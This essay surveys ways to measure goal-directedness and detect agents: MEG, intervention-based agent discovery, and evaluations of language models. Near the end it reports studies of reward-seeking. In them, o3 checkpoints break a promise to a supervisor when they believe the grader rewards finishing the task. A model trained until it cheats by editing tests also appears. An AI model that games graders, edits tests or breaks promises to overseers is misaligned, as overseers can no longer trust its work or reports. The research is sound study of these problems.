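MEG is never negative, and it is zero for a system that chooses uniformly at random. It reaches its maximum, the sum of ln k over all decisions, when the system follows the only optimal policy. Ties reduce the score. If two of four moves are tied for best, even a perfect agent gets only ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats for that decision instead of ln 4 = 1.39.

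A system can't score above zero for a goal it has no influence over. If nothing the system does affects the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, so the gain over uniform guessing is zero.

A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. This suits agent detection, since avoiding cheese is also a goal. An observer who wants to distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice.

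*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves a theorem about "pseudo-terminal goals". Suppose that once some intermediate variables are known, the decisions give no further information about a later target. Then the system's MEG for the intermediate variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. The proof gives each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility under the new goal as under the original one, so the same predictions are available. For example, if a mouse's moves affect tomorrow's meal only through where it is tonight, an observer can look for evidence of goal-directedness in tonight's location without waiting for the meal.

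The screening condition is easy to violate. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, to stay comfortable. Comfort depends on the weather as well as the umbrella, so the umbrella alone doesn't screen off comfort. The person's MEG is 0.69 for comfort but zero for having an umbrella, because a utility function on the umbrella alone can't favour it only on wet days. Adding the weather to the intermediate variables brings the MEG back to 0.69.

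### The CliffWorld experiments

The paper tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment replaced a fraction ε of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. Another extended the goal from one square to as many as four, with an optimal policy for each version. The table gives MEG in nats, first for the reward that defined the task and then for the best goal that a small neural network found.

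| Policy | Task's own reward | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The scores fall towards zero as the policy gets noisier, as they should, but the first drop seems too large. Making a tenth of the moves random reduces the score for the task's own reward from 37.8 to 2.4. If there are four moves and one is best, an observer who modelled the noise correctly would still keep about three-quarters of the evidence. The score probably drops so far because the random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent avoids mistakes that lose a lot of reward. So MEG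 has the opposite weakness to the fixed slip rate, and an agent can look almost aimless if its mistakes don't depend on how much reward they lose. The neural network can partly compensate by finding a goal for which those mistakes lose little reward.

Widening the goal from one square to three more than halves the score for the task's own reward, although adding a fourth square raises it slightly. Easier goals usually give less evidence because more policies achieve them, which makes success less surprising. In the ten-fork maze, an object that always comes out at the magenta balloon scores ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats for the goal of reaching that balloon. For the goal of reaching any of the four balloons, the most random successful policy visits each a quarter of the time, so the score is 6.93 − ln 4 = 5.55. For the goal of reaching any exit in the left half of the maze, only the first turn matters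 and the score is 0.69.

The learned goal's score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, as would an agent that wanted only those squares. This narrower goal predicts the policy better than the real one does. The search also fell short for a single goal square. It reached 34.3, but a perfect search would have reached about 37.8, because the network should be able to represent something close to the true reward.

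### How MEG differs from a Bayes factor

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The comparison on the balloon grid was stronger because it also included a device model. Suppose an object turns left at all ten forks because it can't turn right. It always comes out at the leftmost exit, so if the goal can be any exit, its MEG is the maximum of 6.93 nats. The device model "always turn left" predicts the path just as well, but MEG doesn't include it. A high score therefore rules out chance, but doesn't show whether a simple mechanism would explain the behaviour.

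MEG also uses the best-fitting goal and β, with no penalty for having searched for them. If the observer knows the whole policy, a coin-flipping mouse still scores zero for every goal. But the score can be badly inflated when the observer has to estimate it from a few trials. After one trial, every mouse gets the maximum of 0.69 nats, because an infinite β fits perfectly if the mouse reached the cheese, and an infinitely negative β fits perfectly if it didn't. For a coin-flipping mouse, the inflation shrinks to about 0.02 nats per trial after 24 trials, but it would be much larger for a neural network that could represent thousands of goals.

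A Bayes factor includes the penalty for fitting β. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese on 19 of 24 trials. With the best-fitting β, the odds favour the goal over chance by 78 to 1. Averaging over all slip rates instead, as on the balloon grid, lowers the odds to 16 to 1.

The two methods are easy to combine. An observer can use soft-optimal policies as the agent models, average over a list of goals and values of β, and compare the result with a mixture of devices. This would keep MEG's more realistic account of mistakes and add the comparison that MEG leaves out.

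### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on some difficult versions of the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition implies that any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

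The zero-influence result resolves this, because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the calculation but point out that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal. The more serious problem is that a hungry mouse searching every corner of an empty grid also scores zero, even though it has a goal. To detect that goal, the observer would have to put cheese in the grid or choose a target that the search does affect, such as how much of the grid the mouse has inspected.

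Another version replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the result applies depends on what counts as affecting the utility. Strictly, the result requires that the causal diagram contain no path from the decision to the utility, and a diagram of the black hole might well contain one. But the proof only needs every policy to have the same expected utility, which is true here, so MEG is still zero. If the utility also depends on how soon the mouse falls in, its moves affect the utility and MEG can be positive. That seems right, since how quickly the mouse approaches the black hole is part of its behaviour.

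The result doesn't help with Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goals have no natural level of detail. MEG is biased towards finer descriptions of the target. They can never lower the best score, because every utility function on the coarse variable is still available on the fine one. The object that always reaches the magenta balloon scores 6.93 nats for magenta and 5.55 for balloons in general, even if any balloon would have satisfied its real goal. Moving the magenta balloon would help to distinguish the two goals, and so would a penalty for longer goal descriptions.

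Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, avoid the problem by not naming a goal. They score behaviour on five features, including how well past actions predict the next one and how uncertain an action remains once you know the agent's surroundings. They take this uncertainty as a sign of competing options, and so of intention, though they don't think it is enough by itself. In the mouse example, MEG rises by exactly as much as this uncertainty falls. The 80-per-cent mouse has an uncertainty of 0.50 nats and a MEG of 0.19, which add up to ln 2, while the perfect mouse has no uncertainty and the highest possible MEG.

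Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is the hardest to answer. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. The causal diagram therefore contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from it doesn't work. Letting one mouse go first removes the loop but not the strategic problem. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

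An observer can still treat one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and measure the other's MEG. This is reasonable if the first mouse follows a settled habit. If the first mouse would change its policy in response to its rival's, the expected utilities are calculated for situations that wouldn't occur, and the observer needs a model of both mice together. The zero-influence result doesn't help here, because both mice affect the outcome.

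### Separating effort from ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that MEG and similar measures don't separate a system's goal-directedness from its ability. Whether MEG separates them depends on the causal model. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. If the model includes the cheese's position but not what the mouse smelled, the mouse's MEG is 0.19, the same as for a mouse with a perfect nose that carelessly goes the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. If the model also includes what the mouse smelled, following its nose is the only optimal policy and its MEG is 0.69. But an observer seldom knows a system's limitations well enough to include them in the model.

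Everitt and colleagues estimate those limitations from separate tests. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random actions. A negative score means it did worse than random, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

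The tests take place in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. One reading of a 10 cm block is therefore typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm.

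Everitt and colleagues test how well a model *can* measure by asking it for the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 17.3 cm and the model's own towers averaged 16.4 cm, for example, the model would score 1.4/2.3, or about 0.6, which is its gain over a random pair divided by the simulated builder's gain.

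Three other tasks use the same method. In the first, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also builds the towers, while the environment replaces 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The third adds the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks, in March and April 2025.

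Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, building worse towers than it could have.

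A longer conversation might have made the models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. They generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block tower, but they stayed well below what its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made its results worse.

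The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But the score is only reliable if the models use their full ability in the subtasks. A model that took only one measurement everywhere would seem to be bad at measuring and could then get a perfect score. A low score is also ambiguous, because it only concerns the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model pursuing that goal efficiently would seem to put little effort into the task with the blocks. The score also doesn't distinguish agents from devices, because a fixed program that did equally well in the subtasks and the full task would get a 1.

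*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moves to a goal square on a grid when it can see the whole map. The model made an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the researchers decoded from its internal activity, which suggests that many of its errors came from misperceiving the grid.

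Other mistakes looked more like the effect of a second goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The 75 per cent figure rests on few moves, since only about 3 per cent were non-optimal. But in another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. If the goal square is the only target, MEG treats moves towards the key as noise. An observer who adds the key to the target variables can test whether a preference for the key predicts those moves.

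## Testing for an agent by changing what its actions do

Removing the locked door but leaving the key revealed a preference that the original task had hidden, because in that task fetching the key was also the way to reach the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. It begins with two objections to criteria that rely on compression.

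### A single choice and a lucky rock

The policy for a very small problem can't be compressed. If a system chooses once between left and right, its whole policy takes one bit to state, and no goal has a shorter description than that. A Bayes factor gives only weak evidence in this case, because a model that predicts the choice with certainty is favored by just 2 to 1 over a model that gives each option equal probability.

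The other objection is that these criteria depend only on what a system actually does, so someone using them can mistake luck for purpose. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the rock could have been any of 100 sizes and only one stops the water, the hypothesis that the rock has the goal of stopping the water makes its actual size 100 times as probable as chance does.

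One reply is to collect more data. A Bayes factor is calculated from observations, so even a one-bit policy can provide plenty of evidence if the system applies it repeatedly. The mouse that went to the cheese 80 per cent of the time provided about 4.6 nats in 24 trials. Orseau and colleagues likewise expect an observer's initial bias to fade as the path gets longer. Repeating the same test doesn't help with the rock, which will block the same pipe tomorrow, but using different pipes does. In ten pipes of different widths, the rock will fit one at most, while a plumber who picks a rock for each pipe will block all ten.

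This reply works if the data include the right variation. It doesn't specify which variation to look for, and that variation may not occur for a long time, since a rock may sit in one pipe for a century. It also doesn't establish whether the system could have learned about the change. If somebody moves the cheese, a mouse that runs to the old place the next morning may still want cheese as much as before.

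### Adapting to a different world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse can't see the cheese before it chooses. The outcome (U) is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

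A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, these two figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will now choose left.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each of the three variables a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is the cheese's usual place.

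Lifting the mouse into the right-hand square on one trial changes X but not its mechanism, and the mouse can't prepare for it. A mechanism intervention changes the ice, or where the cheese usually is, on every trial, so the mouse can learn about the change from earlier trials. The experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, then estimates its new policy from many more trials. If the policy has changed, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism that caused the change to the mechanism of D.

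### Telling goals from means

Our mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese's usual place, but it presumably cares only about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by looking for terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of V still responds after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting any other variable.
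- The mechanism of V stops responding once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting any other variable.

The arrow from the cheese's usual place meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut off for the first condition. For the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position random whatever the mouse chooses, so the mouse has no reason to adapt. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the cheese arrives with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, because its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

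The second condition excludes things that change for no purpose. A wooden door sticks more in a wetter climate, so its "policy" for responding to a push depends on the weather. But it would stick just as much if nobody ever needed to go through it.

Two algorithms turn these ideas into a procedure. One finds the arrows by taking every ordered pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, varying the first and checking whether the second responds. It then tests the arrows between mechanisms to see which are terminal. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs.

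The other algorithm uses terminal edges to identify the agents. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither.

The procedure can take a lot of work. In a discussion of the forum version of *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton (2022) puts the running time at roughly the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs of variables, but the algorithm as written may also have to try every setting of the other variables for each pair. With twenty two-valued variables, that would mean 262,144 settings per pair.

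This procedure does not identify something as an agent just because its behaviour fits a trivial goal. A clockwork mouse that always turns right fits the goal of turning right, but its policy never responds to anything, so the algorithm finds no decision. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) needs an extra rule to exclude the mouse. It defines an agent as something whose policy is a best response to some utility function in every context. A utility function that values all outcomes equally makes every policy a best response, so the paper also requires a "non-trivial" agent to have different policies in at least two contexts. This rule is less strict than Kenton and colleagues' second condition. It still admits the wooden door, because the door's behaviour changes and the constant utility function permits any change.

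The number of agents can depend on how finely the observer describes the system. In an actor-critic system, a common design for learning programs, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor pursues a high prediction and the critic an accurate one, so the algorithms find two agents, neither of which pursues the reward itself. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's predictions shows a single agent pursuing the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams, and Jørgensen and colleagues explain formally why the coarse one is a faithful summary of the fine one.

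### What the correctness theorem assumes

In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), Kenton and colleagues say that the method needs a given set of variables and certain assumptions. By their theorem, the two algorithms together correctly identify every decision, utility and agent if five assumptions hold.

1. **Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.** If a person and a robot share a utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's response, the algorithm treats both its decision and its utility as chance variables.
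2. **Agents make the best response in every situation.** A well-fed mouse that doesn't bother to adapt will look like clockwork.
3. **Agents break ties in a fixed order.** Once the mouse's choices stop mattering, all policies are equally good. If it still switches sides whenever the cheese moves, out of habit, its terminal edge disappears and the algorithm misses it.
4. **Only decisions have incoming terminal edges.** Suppose a lab assistant roughens the ice whenever the cheese moves, to help the mouse. The algorithm will label the mouse's position a decision, although the assistant is the one adapting.
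5. **The experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable.** If the experimenter can only raise the chance of slipping from 0.25 to 0.4, choosing right is still best and the mouse's response to ice never shows.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. The second is also demanding, since few animals or trained systems respond optimally to every change. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds real decisions, though it may add false ones. Those conditions are that the system cares enough about something in the diagram to adapt, and that the experimenter can make a change that the system can respond to and that alters its best policy.

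A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one. If the cheese has moved and the mouse still goes right, it may have no goal, it may not have noticed the change, or its old habit may be hard to break.

### Thermostats, frozen networks and their makers

Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the cooler on and makes the room colder still. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues don't count it, Dennett's borderline case, as an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

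Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't count.

Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's policy network a strong case for the intentional stance, but it would not count as an agent under the test of adaptation. Its weights are fixed, so if the rules changed to favour the player with less territory, it would go on playing as before. The disagreement is partly about what the observer wants to know. Treating the network as an agent helps an observer predict its next move under the ordinary rules, and its failure under the new ones can be explained as a false belief about the rules. But to explain why its moves suit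 its goal, the observer has to look at its training.

Including the creation process in the candidate system can change which incentives the system appears to have. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions would change the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The whole system then adapts to its influence on opinions, although the diagram of the finished recommender suggests that it has no incentive to control them.

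The test's result also changes when the observer leaves the maker's blueprint out of the diagram. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint counts as the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer does, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. An observer could easily conclude that the thermometer is an agent.

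Ryan Carey, in a comment on zac_kenton's post, argues that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Applying it to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy, and Carey doubts that this has an objective answer. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt wants to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being remade.

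Everitt points to repeated trials as a way to decide what counts as a policy, since whatever carries over from one trial to the next is part of the mechanism. This works for the mouse but helps less with the reflex, because nobody can rerun evolution with different predators. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the method of Kenton and colleagues requires the observer to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer.

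A more informative verdict would include how quickly a system adapts and to what. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by intervening at different timescales, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without an intervention. By these measures, the thermostat doesn't adapt at all, while a company that makes thermostats might adapt within a few months.

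### Systems that adapt within a conversation

MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. A model may therefore count as an agent on its own, not only together with its training, even though its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Suppose a model is tidying a folder, and its user explains that the "archive" and "delete" commands have swapped functions for the day. If the model then swaps the commands it uses, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do without being retrained.

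Whether this meets the definition depends on what the observer calls the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps the whole conversation to the next action, it has not changed, because the news about the commands is only another input. If the policy is how the model tidies folders after it receives the news, it has changed.

The first reading seems too strict. In principle, some fixed rule also maps a person's whole life experience to their next action, so on that reading no person would ever adapt. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem with the mouse by letting its policy change between trials but not during one. An observer can treat a conversation the same way, counting what the model learned before a task as part of its policy and what it receives during the task as input. A frozen network that can learn from its context may then pass, while one that can't, such as AlphaGo's policy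 network, still fails.

A model could pass without caring about the files, by doing whatever the latest message implies. The second condition for a terminal edge helps distinguish these cases. If the user adds that a backup will restore every file whatever the model does, a model that was protecting the files no longer has a reason to swap the commands. A model that still swaps them may be following the user's apparent wishes, which would be a different goal, or repeating instructions out of habit.

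### Choosing an experiment that separates the models

An intervention produces more data, which an observer can score like any other data. The advantage is that the observer can choose a situation in which the rival models make different predictions. For example, the mouse could be modelled as a cheese-seeker, which makes whichever choice is more likely to get the cheese; a clockwork mouse, which always chooses right; or a side-follower, which chooses the side where the cheese usually is, without allowing for the ice. "Reversed ice" sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four.

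| World | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Cheese-seeker | Clockwork mouse | Side-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | Right | Right | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 30% | Left | Right | Left |
| Reversed ice | 30% | Left | Right | Right |
| Both changes | 70% | Right | Right | Left |

Suppose each model makes its predicted choice with probability 0.9. In the original world, all three assign the same probability to any given sequence of choices, so even a million trials wouldn't change the odds. MEG can't separate them either, because it scores behaviour only in the situations the mouse meets. Once the cheese has moved and the mouse has had time to learn, each choice of left favours the cheese-seeker over the clockwork mouse by 9 to 1. If the mouse chooses left in nine of ten trials, the odds favour the cheese-seeker by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1.

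The side-follower model predicts those ten trials just as well as the cheese-seeker model, and only changing the ice can distinguish them. Changing the ice and the cheese together would expose the side-follower but not the clockwork mouse. An observer should therefore write down the rival models before deciding what to change.

In a fourth model, the mouse repeats whichever choice has brought cheese more often. This model makes the same predictions as the cheese-seeker model in every row. Kenton and colleagues would count such a mouse as an agent, since it adapts because of the cheese. For an observer who compares description lengths, it is another borderline case, because the rule is about as short as the goal. The two models make different predictions if the mouse can see the change before its first trial, since only a mouse that plans would choose correctly on that trial.

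A device model with a separate rule for every world can match any results after the fact, but in a new world it has to assign left and right equal probability. The cheese-seeker model assigns the better choice a probability of 0.9. If the mouse gets to learn about each of eight new worlds and then makes the better choice on one trial in each, the odds for the cheese-seeker model are (0.9/0.5)⁸, or about 110 to 1. If the experimenter can alter twenty features of the world, each with two settings, the device model needs more than a million separate rules to cover every world.

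*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that such tables are infeasible in any complex setting. It cites Richens and Everitt's (2024) theorem that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. Trivial goals have the same problem as tables. A goal that prescribes the observed response in each of the eight worlds would need a longer description for every new world.

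### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The same method can test which of two goals a system has. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

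Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They train the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat the new belief as fact, because a capable model may disbelieve a belief stated in the prompt or recognise a test. The documents describe only what various parties prefer, never how a model behaves, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

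Giving a model a single new belief would be an ambiguous test. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact "comprehension". If a model starts writing comprehensions after coming to believe that the grader rewards them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a pilot experiment in which a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership received documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

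Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader (G) prefers a feature f and the other party (D) prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. For most comparisons the researchers use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much closer to that limit.

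They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

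Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

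In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the gap is large mainly because the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned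 to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

These checks make a positive gap fairly convincing evidence that beliefs about the grader influence behaviour. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the retrained models sometimes failed to recall the new belief while working. The evidence that the gap grows over training comes from a single run. In the discussion of a forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that training on invented documents may stop working as models get better at noticing false information.

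The experiment doesn't establish whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake. It might want approval only because a low score would lead to further training that changes its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, because a model with either one follows the grader while it is present. The first condition for a terminal edge suggests that, to tell them apart, the experimenter would also have to convince the model that its scores no longer affect its training or anything else, and then see whether it still does what the grader rewards.

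## Checking the verdict against internal states

Højmark and colleagues trained new beliefs into a model but still judged the result by its behaviour. If two systems would do the same thing in every possible situation, no score or intervention based on behaviour can tell them apart. Behaviour is therefore enough to detect an agent only if two such systems could never differ in whether they contain one.

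### A table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block described such a pair in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviourism*. Programmers store every sensible conversation of up to an hour in a machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

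Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a modern version in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They imagine a table that stores a language model's answers to a huge list of inputs. Some of the answers might look like strategic deception, but nobody could learn to spot new lies from the table's internals, because the storage addresses follow no pattern.

A lookup table with enough entries would probably qualify as an agent under the tests in the earlier sections, because a goal would still be the shortest explanation of its answers. It could even pass the adaptation test if it had entries for conversations in which somebody mentions that the world has changed.

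A defender of the intentional stance can reply that such a table is impossibly large. A table that only guides a walker to a goal on an open 7 × 7 grid needs 49 × 48 = 2,352 entries, one for each way to place the walker and the goal. If each of the other 47 squares can also be a wall, the table needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries, and on a 15 × 15 grid about 7 × 10⁷¹. With just ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that copes with so many situations must work out its answers from something more compact.

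Block's argument is about what intelligence means, so it requires only that the table be possible in principle. An observer who deals with real systems can accept the reply that the table would be too large to build, but that reply doesn't cover simple behaviour, since a table of 2,352 entries fits on the cheapest chip. It also rules out only tables, and a compact mechanism might still be nothing like a planner.

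### Reading internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when an observer may treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. The machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule for moving between states. The observer supplies a hidden variable that the beliefs are about, a model of how that variable changes and produces the machine's inputs, and a map ψ from each state to a probability distribution over the variable.

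The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, the new belief must be

ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y).

Here h′ is the new value of the hidden variable, and the probabilities on the right come from the old belief and the model. Biehl and Virgo add actions and a reward. There must be a decision problem in which the machine's output in every state is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

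A toy mouse with two states, L and R, illustrates how this works. At each step it smells cheese on the left or on the right. Smelling it on the left puts the mouse in state L, and smelling it on the right puts it in state R, whatever its previous state. In L it steps left, and in R it steps right.

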